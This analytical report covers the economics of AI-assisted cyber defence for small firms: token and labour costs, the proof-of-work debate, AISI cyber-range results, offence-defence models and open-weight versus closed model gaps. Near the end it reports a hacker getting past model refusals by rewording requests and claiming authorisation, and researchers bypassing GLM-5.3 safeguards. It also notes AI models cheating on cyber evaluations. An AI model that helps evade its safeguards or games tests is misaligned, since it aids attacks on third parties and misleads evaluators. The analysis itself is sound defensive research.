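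| Checking findings | 40 per scan, 45 minutes each | | | 120 |
| Reviewing, testing and installing fixes | 10 per scan, 2 hours each | | | 80 |
| Alerting software | 50 computers, $6 a month each | | $3,600 | |
| AI analysis of alerts | 20 a day, 16 cents each | $1,170 | | |
| Checking alerts the AI passes on | 5 a day, 10 minutes each | | | 304 |
| Updates, backups and accounts | 2 hours a week | | | 104 |
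| **Total** | | **$6,370** | **$4,800** | **608** |

The human hours cost $45,600, which brings the total to about $56,800, or $1,135 per employee. Tokens make up 11% of the total and human work 80%. If tokens became free, the firm would save $6,370 a year, while halving the false alarms that reach a person would save $11,400.

This is less than half of the $2,500 to $2,800 per employee that Huntress gives as the cost of full protection, but it leaves out insurance, certification, staff training, new equipment and the cost of recovering from a successful attack. It would not stop a determined state. The 608 hours are about 30% of a full-time job, and nobody is on duty overnight. An outside provider that took over the alerts day and night would save the firm money if it charged less than about $40 per employee a month.

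The bill also gives a rough minimum size for a firm to afford this protection. If the work on alerts and the cost of alerting software grow with headcount and everything else stays fixed, *F* is $29,200 and *c* is about $551. With a budget of $1,000 a head, a firm needs about 65 staff, so the 50-person firm falls slightly short. A firm that writes no software and rents all its applications could skip the scans, the subscriptions, and the work of checking and fixing what the scans find. This would reduce *F* to $7,800 and the minimum size to about 17 staff.

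## Must a defender outspend its attacker?

The 50-person firm's bill covers four scans a year. Whether that is enough depends partly on how hard attackers search the same systems, and AI has made their searches cheaper too. If the side that spends more always wins, a small firm will lose to any attacker with a larger budget, however cheap its own tools are.

### The proof-of-work argument

Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026) that defence has become a spending race. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. AISI then reported that the model got further into a simulated network the more tokens it used. Breunig concluded that defenders win "by paying more" rather than by being clever, so they must spend more tokens looking for exploits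 in their own systems than attackers will spend.

The comparison is with cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, whose proof-of-work system makes computers compete by guessing numbers until one passes a test. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so a competitor with twice the computing power wins twice as often. Breunig expects programmers to add a third phase after writing and reviewing code, in which AI searches for exploits until the budget runs out. Cheaper tokens wouldn't end the race, because attackers would get them too. Only the market value of an exploit limits the spending, since it makes no sense to spend $50,000 finding one that sells for $10,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who shared the argument, thought it implied a strong economic incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

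If Breunig is right, the amount a defender must spend depends on what its flaws are worth to other people, not on its own size or income. Volunteers whose code runs inside banks would then have no hope of spending enough to secure it.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, replied on his blog, antirez, that proof of work is the wrong analogy. In proof of work, enough guesses will always find a winning number. But a program has a limited number of meaningfully different states, and repeated runs of one model eventually cover every line of reasoning that the model is capable of. Further runs then find nothing new, because the limit is the model's intelligence rather than the budget.

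Sanfilippo's example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system. The code fails to check where a range of data begins, which does no harm by itself. It also lets a number overflow, and under the right conditions it enters a branch that should never run. An attacker has to combine all of these to exploit the flaw. When Sanfilippo tried weak models, they sometimes reported one of the mistakes because it looked like a familiar kind of bug, but they couldn't explain how the mistakes fitted together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer things up but still didn't understand the flaw. He expects those with better models and earlier access to them to win. This was an informal trial on one bug, so it can't show how common such flaws are.

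The disagreement is about the chance *p* that a single run finds a particular flaw. Ten independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and further runs bring that as close to certainty as the budget allows. This works only if *p* is above zero, and in practice one in a billion is as bad as zero. Breunig's argument depends on *p* being above zero for nearly every flaw, while Sanfilippo thinks it is zero for weak models and subtle flaws.

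Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what a defender can count on when *p* stays above zero. They study AI assistants, which attackers can trick with instructions hidden in a document, but their proof covers any fixed list of flaws. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, that each round of testing has at least a 10% chance of finding each one, and that fixes work and last. The chance that at least one flaw survives *t* rounds is then at most 20 × 0.9ᵗ, which drops below 1% after 73 rounds. The number of rounds needed depends mostly on the flaw that is hardest to find. If each round has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, the defender would wait about a thousand rounds on average.

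### What a hundred million tokens buys

Breunig relied on AISI's results from a cyber range called "The Last Ones". The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts on an ordinary machine without any passwords. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) says it has to steal logins, move from machine to machine and copy an internal database. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

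| Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | none | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By late July, four closed models had finished the range, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by AISI and its American counterpart.

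The evidence supports part of Breunig's reading. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* predicted further gains beyond that limit, especially for recent models.

However, Breunig's further claim that the models showed no sign of diminishing returns doesn't follow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found no plateau, but each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. If that amount is five steps, a model given 10 million tokens needs an extra 90 million to get five steps further, and another 900 million for the next five. In proof of work,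 someone who outspends a rival ten to one wins ten times as often, but on the range the same advantage adds only a few steps.

Weaker models behaved more as Sanfilippo predicted. AISI reports that until recently many models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost without improving the results. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. Better models also achieved more with the same budget. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the earlier one, and it was the first model to complete AISI's other range, an attack on an industrial control system.

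Spending more on tokens seems to help smarter models more. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Crosley quotes a finding from AISI's *More compute, more capability* that this trend is about 60% steeper when models get 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A rich attacker with a mediocre model may therefore get stuck where a poorer attacker with a better model would not.

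Breunig's figure of $12,500 for a Mythos Preview run was far too high. He priced all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the model's price for output, but most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later priced 100-million-token runs with other models at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of those four models finished the range. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed.

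At $85 a run, a million tokens cost 85 cents, although Anthropic's list price for a million Opus input tokens is $5. The cost is probably lower because an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, and AI companies give a large discount on repeated text.

Nobody seems to have published the price of a finished run. Crosley estimates a few hundred dollars, because Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus. At $425 a run, a finished attack would cost about $1,400 if three runs in ten succeeded and about $700 if six in ten did. Twenty hours of expert work at $75 an hour would cost $1,500. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5 at 40% of Mythos Preview's prices, which would cut the cost of the same run to about $170. Lower prices mean that many more people can afford to attack, which is consistent with Breunig's expectation that both sides would benefit from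 them.

Attackers can also try again. Crosley calculates that, if runs are independent, a model that finishes three in ten runs has a 97% chance of finishing at least one of ten, and a model that finishes one in ten has a 65% chance. On a real network, a failed run may set off an alarm and get the attacker thrown out, which makes the next attempt harder.

The range has no such alarms and no defenders. The attacker starts inside and isn't penalised for noisy behaviour, and the designers built in a way through. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In April AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and live response, but by late October the blog where it publishes such work listed no results from one. AISI also found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, which may have inflated some scores.

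A bigger problem for the proof-of-work argument is that the range shows attackers getting further with more tokens, but doesn't measure how much a defender would have to spend to stop them. A defender could need to spend fairly little when an attack has many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would have to pass each step about 96% of the time. A defender who cut the model's chance of passing one unavoidable step to 50% would reduce its overall success rate to about 16%. Real networks usually have a way around any single step, so the defender would gain less.

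### Two searches of the same code

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to a contest between an attacker and a defender, although Anthropic ran it to study teamwork among AI agents. Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities in two ways. In one, separate copies of Mythos Preview each examined an assigned part of the projects' core code and together found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, while another agent judged whether each finding was new and valid. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens.

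The group used about 102,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the separate agents used about 310,000. About half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside the core code, where the separate agents were not told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find. A small defender can do the same at no cost by not limiting its scans to the parts of a program it worries about most.

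These results support both Breunig and Sanfilippo. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate when it stopped, so 27 million tokens were not enough to find every flaw in the 15 projects. But a group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents working the same way found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, unless the two groups used very different numbers of tokens.

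The most useful figure for a defender is the overlap between the two searches, which was only 12 vulnerabilities. If the group of 45 worked for the defender and the separate agents worked for an attacker, the defender would outspend the attacker four to one and find almost thirteen times as many flaws, yet the attacker would still know of nine that the defender had missed. Outspending an attacker evidently doesn't guarantee safety, but being outspent is much worse. With the roles reversed, the attacker would know of 254 flaws that the defender had missed.

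### Why extra spending helps attackers first

Before these tools existed, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides get better at finding unknown flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

An invented example shows why. A program has 20 flaws. An attacker finds each one with chance *a*, the defender finds and fixes each one with chance *d*, and neither search affects the other. The attacker can use only what the defender has missed, which on average comes to

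20*a*(1 − *d*)

| Attacker's chance *a* | Defender's chance *d* | Flaws left to the attacker alone | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 64% |

When both sides are bad at searching, they find few flaws and rarely the same ones. As both improve to finding 50% of the flaws, the number that only the attacker finds nearly triples. Beyond that point it falls, because the defender misses fewer flaws. The last column matters because an attacker may need only one flaw. By that measure, the defender is no safer when each side finds 90% of the flaws than when each finds 10%, and it becomes safe only when it finds nearly all of them.

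The example also shows why a small amount of defensive searching achieves so little. When *a* is 0.1, the defender has to fix ten flaws to deprive the attacker of one, because the attacker would have missed the other nine. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, argued in 2005 that, for this reason, defenders who hunt for flaws hardly affect attackers. When *a* is 0.9, nearly every fix removes a flaw the attacker would have found. Cheap attack tools raise *a*, so they make defensive searching more worthwhile than it used to be.

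Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army that can cover only half a border loses to an enemy who goes through the gap, but doubling the army's size may close the gap.

Their formula also shows that a defender must outspend a weak attacker by a wide margin but can spend far less than a very strong one. It measures effort in units that each find one flaw on average, up to the total. Suppose the defender of the 20-flaw program wants the attacker to find, on average, no more than one flaw that the defender missed. Against an attacker who spends 2 units, the defender needs 10, five times as much. Against 10 units it needs 18, and against 20 it needs 19. It still needs only 19 against 40 units, or 4,000, because 20 units are already enough for the attacker to find every remaining flaw.

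This is too favourable to defenders, because the last flaws usually take more effort to find than the first. If each unit of effort turns up one of the 20 flaws at random, including ones already found, the defender needs about 60 units to hold an attacker with unlimited money to one flaw on average. That is three times as much but still finite, whereas no finite amount would be enough against unlimited money in a proof-of-work contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that diminishing returns didn't overturn their result.

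Sanfilippo's ceiling is harder to overcome. If the defender's model can't detect three of the 20 flaws however much the defender spends, *d* can't exceed 0.85, and an attacker with a better model can find those three. A small defender therefore needs to consider how good its model must be separately from how much to use it.

### When attacking stops paying

A defender might not have to find nearly every flaw if it can make searching for them unprofitable for attackers. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to how much it will spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage from break-ins. The attacker sees this choice and then decides how hard to search.

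The game is a race to find a single flaw. The defender finds it at a rate *m*, so if *m* is 2 a year, finding it takes six months on average. The attacker puts in an effort *x* and finds the flaw at a rate *rx*, where *r* is how productive its search is. The attacker therefore gets there first with chance

*rx*/(*rx* + *m*)

An attacker that breaks in earns *v* a year until the defender repairs the break-in. Repairs happen at a rate *μ*, so the attacker can expect to earn *v*/*μ* from each break-in. It pays *k* per unit of effort, whether or not it breaks in.

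The attacker's first small amount of effort is the most productive. Each unit raises its chance of winning by about *r*/*m*, which is worth *rv*/(*mμ*) and costs *k*. If even that isn't worth the money, no larger effort is either. Attacking is therefore unprofitable when

*mμ* ≥ *rv*/*k*

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, *rv*/*k* is 4, and *m* and *μ* both start at 1. The attacker searches hard enough to win the race half the time. The defender can stop the attack by doubling both rates or quadrupling either one. Faster repair helps the defender as much as faster discovery, which suits a firm that can restore its systems from backups in an afternoon but has nobody who can search code.

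Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. Let *κ* be the cost of adding one unit to the discovery rate, and *L* the defender's loss for each year that an intruder stays. If the repair rate is fixed, the defender should pay for full deterrence only when

*κ* ≤ *Lk*/(2*rv*)

When *L* is 8, as in the example, that means a price of 1 or less. At a price of 2 or more, the defender does best to buy no extra discovery and accept the attacks. Between 1 and 2, it should pay for some protection and expect attacks to continue. So a small firm that is occasionally broken into may be spending the right amount. The rule also implies that nothing changes if AI lowers *κ* and *k* by the same proportion.

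When attacks were very cheap, the best strategy in Majumdar and Chavan's calculations was to put all the new money into repair. At an eighth of the standard attack cost, a defender that could buy faster repair had an intruder in its system for an average of 0.30 units of time, compared with 0.79 for one that could buy only discovery. The option to buy faster repair also reduced the total cost of protection and losses from 6.57 to 4.10. The units are made up, and the paper doesn't fit them to real attacks.

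The game also shows what happens if AI cheapens some tasks and not others. When a defender buys both discovery and repair, the cheapest deterrence costs

2√(*κη* × *rv*/*k*)

minus an allowance for the defences it already has, where *η* is the cost of adding one unit to the repair rate. Suppose AI makes attackers' searches ten times cheaper and defenders' searches ten times cheaper too, while people still do the repairs at the old price. The two changes cancel inside the square root, and leaving the allowance aside, deterrence costs what it did before. If repair becomes ten times cheaper as well, the cost falls by about two-thirds. That matters to a firm like the 50-person one, whose bill is mostly human work.

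Two of the game's assumptions fit small firms badly. The first is that the attacker earns money for as long as it stays inside, as a spy or someone hijacking computers might. A thief who copies a customer list in an hour gets the whole value *V* at once. The condition for deterrence is then *m* ≥ *rV*/*k*, and faster repair doesn't discourage the theft. The second assumption is that attackers observe the defence before deciding how hard to search. Criminals who send the same exploit to many targets don't study each one first, so a dental practice's defences may protect it without deterring anybody.

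### New code, shared tools and other people's budgets

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but real programs keep changing. If a defender has found 18 of 20 flaws, a new release with four more raises the number left from two to six. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to come out ahead only if they find most of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Majumdar and Chavan allow the number of possible attacks to grow without limit. They prove that the defender eventually deals with any particular attack if it always has some chance of finding that attack and later updates don't undo earlier fixes. At any moment, however, there may be other attacks that it hasn't yet dealt with.

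Breunig's hardening phase partly addresses the problem of new code, because the defender searches each version for vulnerabilities before releasing it. For private code, this gives the defender a head start that neither formula includes. Volunteers who write their code in public get less of a head start, since attackers can read each change as soon as it appears. Checking only the changes is also cheap. Breunig mentions an Anthropic service that reviews code changes for $15 to $20 each, so a firm that makes 50 changes a year would pay at most $1,000.

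The answer also depends on whether the two sides tend to find the same flaws. In the 20-flaw example they search independently, and a defender that only matches its attacker leaves up to five flaws exposed. If both instead use the same model and find flaws in the same order, easiest first, the attacker gets 20(*a* − *d*) flaws when it searches further than the defender and none otherwise. Breunig's rule is then exactly right, because a defender that spends slightly more than its attacker leaves no flaws exposed.

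The truth probably lies between these two cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might find more flaws in common than people do, which would favour defenders. In Anthropic's tests, copies of a model often behaved alike. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Yet the larger of Mythos Preview's two searches found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the smaller one found. A defender that uses the same model as its attackers should expect to find some of the flaws they find. A second search of a different kind will probably help it more than repeating the first.

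A defender also faces more than one attacker. If five attackers each independently find half of the flaws, together they will find 97% of them. A small firm could not hope to match their combined budget. But however many attackers there are and whatever they spend, they can exploit at most the 20(1 − *d*) flaws that the defender has missed.

That limit helps small defenders, because a small program has fewer flaws to find. A booking website with 10,000 lines of code may be cheap to search almost completely, and a state that later spends a million dollars on it can exploit only the flaws that remain. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for its entire cloud exercise, although nobody knows what share of the flaws the exercise found. This reasoning is less reassuring for the operating systems and browsers that a small firm runs, because they contain vast amounts of code that attackers have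 strong reasons to search. The firm depends on whatever their makers and other users spend to secure them.

Buying more tokens isn't enough to secure even the firm's own code, because its staff have to check and fix whatever each scan finds. An attacker doesn't have to fix anything and can usually test an exploit on its own copy of the software.

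## Does a small defender need the most advanced models?

A small defender probably doesn't need the most advanced models as long as its attackers use models that it can get too, as most criminals do. A state may have better models. The developers of the best hacking models also choose which defenders can use them without the usual safeguards, and few of those defenders seem to be small.

### Who can use which model

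In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations in Project Glasswing, which it set up so that defenders could search their software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. At launch, the project covered just a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

Anthropic now offers its best model in two versions. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it runs a programme for defenders called Daybreak.

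Neither company seems to have published how many small organisations it has let in. The number is probably low, because a business such as a dental practice does no cybersecurity work and has no obvious grounds to apply. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, high token costs and changing access rules keep small and medium firms from using the most advanced US models consistently. Even approved users can lose access, as they did when the US government withdrew Mythos 5 for a time in June 2026. A small firm may still benefit indirectly if its security provider or the makers of its software get access. Volunteer projects have a better chance of direct help. For example, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, an initiative to secure open-source software (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate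 Moot*).

Organisations can use an open-weight model without applying for access. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, gave vetted security partners two weeks to test it, and then let anyone download it. The model has 320 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Even at one byte each, they would need 320 gigabytes of memory, so a small firm would probably rent the model from a hosting company.

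Safeguards can get in a defender's way, because investigating an attack can look like planning one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US frontier models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Attackers have less trouble with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published their report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. So a criminal can use GLM-5.3's full capabilities, while a small firm that pays for a better American model may have some legitimate requests refused.

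### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement on earlier models.

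The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, combines many tests into one score. Every 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most capable open-weight model in that field.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests when first published. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Epoch therefore estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, but cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

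| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

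Epoch's figure looks worse for open-weight models than AISI's mainly because Epoch counted back from October, when it made the comparison, while AISI counted back from the open-weight model's release. Measured AISI's way, GLM-5.3 was only 4 to 5 months behind. The time between releases is more useful to a defender who wants to know how long a new ability will take to become freely available. Counting back from today gives the current gap between the best closed and open-weight models, which grows until someone releases a better open-weight model.

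The type of task also matters, since GLM-5.2 trailed by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multistage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier. Lyptus Research compared models by how long the tasks they can do would take a human, and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

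Small changes in a test's settings can affect a model's score more than several months of progress. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model first averaged 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the model never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in the earlier round. CAISI had reported a score of about 9.8 for GLM-5.3, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

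Models may also have seen the answers in training. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking it to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorised from the original program had helped the model. Closed models also use memorised code, so this may not change the gap between open and closed models much. But both kinds will probably do worse on a small firm's private code than on famous open-source projects.

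The gap in general ability is a poor guide to the gap in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind overall in December, a smaller gap than any estimate for cybersecurity. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall and only four in cybersecurity.

Small firms can also lag behind the best closed models if access to them is restricted. So far this delay has been fairly short. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to ordinary customers, but within about six months they could buy a model that scored higher. By October, Opus 5.5 scored 171 on Epoch's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, while the best open-weight model still scored below both. Customers may get less than the score suggests, because evaluators sometimes test models with the safeguards turned off, as UK AISI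 and CAISI did when they compared American models with Kimi K3.

### What a better model adds

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and considered finding flaws separately from developing exploits for them. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at developing exploits. It was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

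It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Together, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The clearest improvement was therefore in a skill that attackers need more than defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

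The testing company XBOW came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. XBOW and Epoch may disagree because they looked at different targets. XBOW specialises in attacks on websites, while Epoch's evidence for a jump came largely from browser engines, operating systems and simulated networks. XBOW's results are probably more relevant to a firm whose only code is a booking website.

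The best-known evidence for cheaper models comes from curl, an open-source library for transferring data. Axios reported that the security company Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Aisle combines proprietary models with open-weight ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise, and it says this costs a fraction of what a brute-force search with a frontier model does. Without knowing how long each search ran or what it cost, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the models. Curl's maintainers had also used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, so the easier flaws were probably gone. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws better than the earlier tools.

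Aisle's success shows that a specialist doesn't need the best model, but a small firm has no specialist and would have to buy a service like Aisle's. Aisle also reports that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and Sanfilippo's trial suggests that weak models sometimes recognise a familiar pattern without understanding the bug.

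Cheaper models did well in other comparisons too. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026). In a private test described in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, even the older GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws that the testers already knew about. One of these flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank.

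XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, thinks cheap models can now keep going on long tasks. Six months earlier they got lost, so running them for longer wasted money. Now a user can afford to run them many times. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 45 DeepSeek runs. If each run is independent, a cheap model with only a 2% chance per run of finding some harder flaw has about a 60% chance of finding it in 45 runs.

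But 45 runs may produce 45 sets of false alarms. At the rates in the 50-person firm's bill, checking one finding costs $56, more than the cost of four Opus runs. Cheap models are therefore better value for attackers than for small defenders, because attackers can test exploits automatically and ignore any that fail, while a small defender's staff have to read the results. A defender can narrow the difference with a tool that checks findings by trying to reproduce them.

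Fewer false alarms may be the best reason for a small firm to pay for a better model. The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed that Mythos Preview raised few of them. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a model that can write exploits can check whether a flaw is real. In the 50-person firm's bill, 120 of the 160 findings a year lead to no fix, and checking those takes 90 hours, or $6,750. A model that halved their number would save $3,375, so the firm could pay up to 65% more for its scans without increasing its total bill. If token use stayed the same, that saving would just about cover the switch from Opus to Fable 5.2, which costs 60% more per input token than Opus's $5 list price, but not to Mythos Preview, which costs five times as much as Opus.

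Finding more real flaws helps a firm less if it can't fix the ones it already knows about. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that several frontier models were already good at finding bugs before Mythos. He said a company panicking about not having Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". A better model can still help a firm with a backlog decide what to fix. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which showed them the minor bugs that mattered.

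Still, some flaws seem to require a better model. In Anthropic's search of open-source projects, the Mythos Preview group found more than six times as many vulnerabilities as the Opus 4.8 group. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview also found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The difference between models is even clearer when they try to exploit flaws. UK AISI and CAISI report that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models averaged 20 successes out of 41.

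Small firms rarely write software like this. They use browsers and operating systems whose makers can afford the best models and, in several cases, got early access to Mythos Preview. But a firm that writes its own website needs a fairly recent model. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5, released the following year, missed 10%.

### Matching the defender's model to the attacker's

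Criminals who attack many targets can do without new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks on unknown flaws by September and guesses that these criminals still earn enough from flaws that are several years old. Small firms can protect themselves from attacks on old flaws by installing updates, whichever model they use. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Axios, found that only about a quarter of the attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a software flaw. A better model for finding flaws would not have stopped the rest.

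Criminals who choose their targets can use the same models as a small firm. Uren describes one hacker with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave vague instructions and let the AI work out the rest, including which flaws to try and how to exploit them. In more than 1,000 sessions the two models flagged only ten requests, and each time the hacker got around this by wording the request less aggressively and saying that the work was authorised. The victims could have bought the same models and searched their own systems first. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer.

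More skilled criminals can get further with GLM-5.3. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the model to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. A small firm could run the same model on the same fixes, but that wouldn't make the update arrive sooner. Having as good a model as the attacker therefore doesn't help much with software that other people write.

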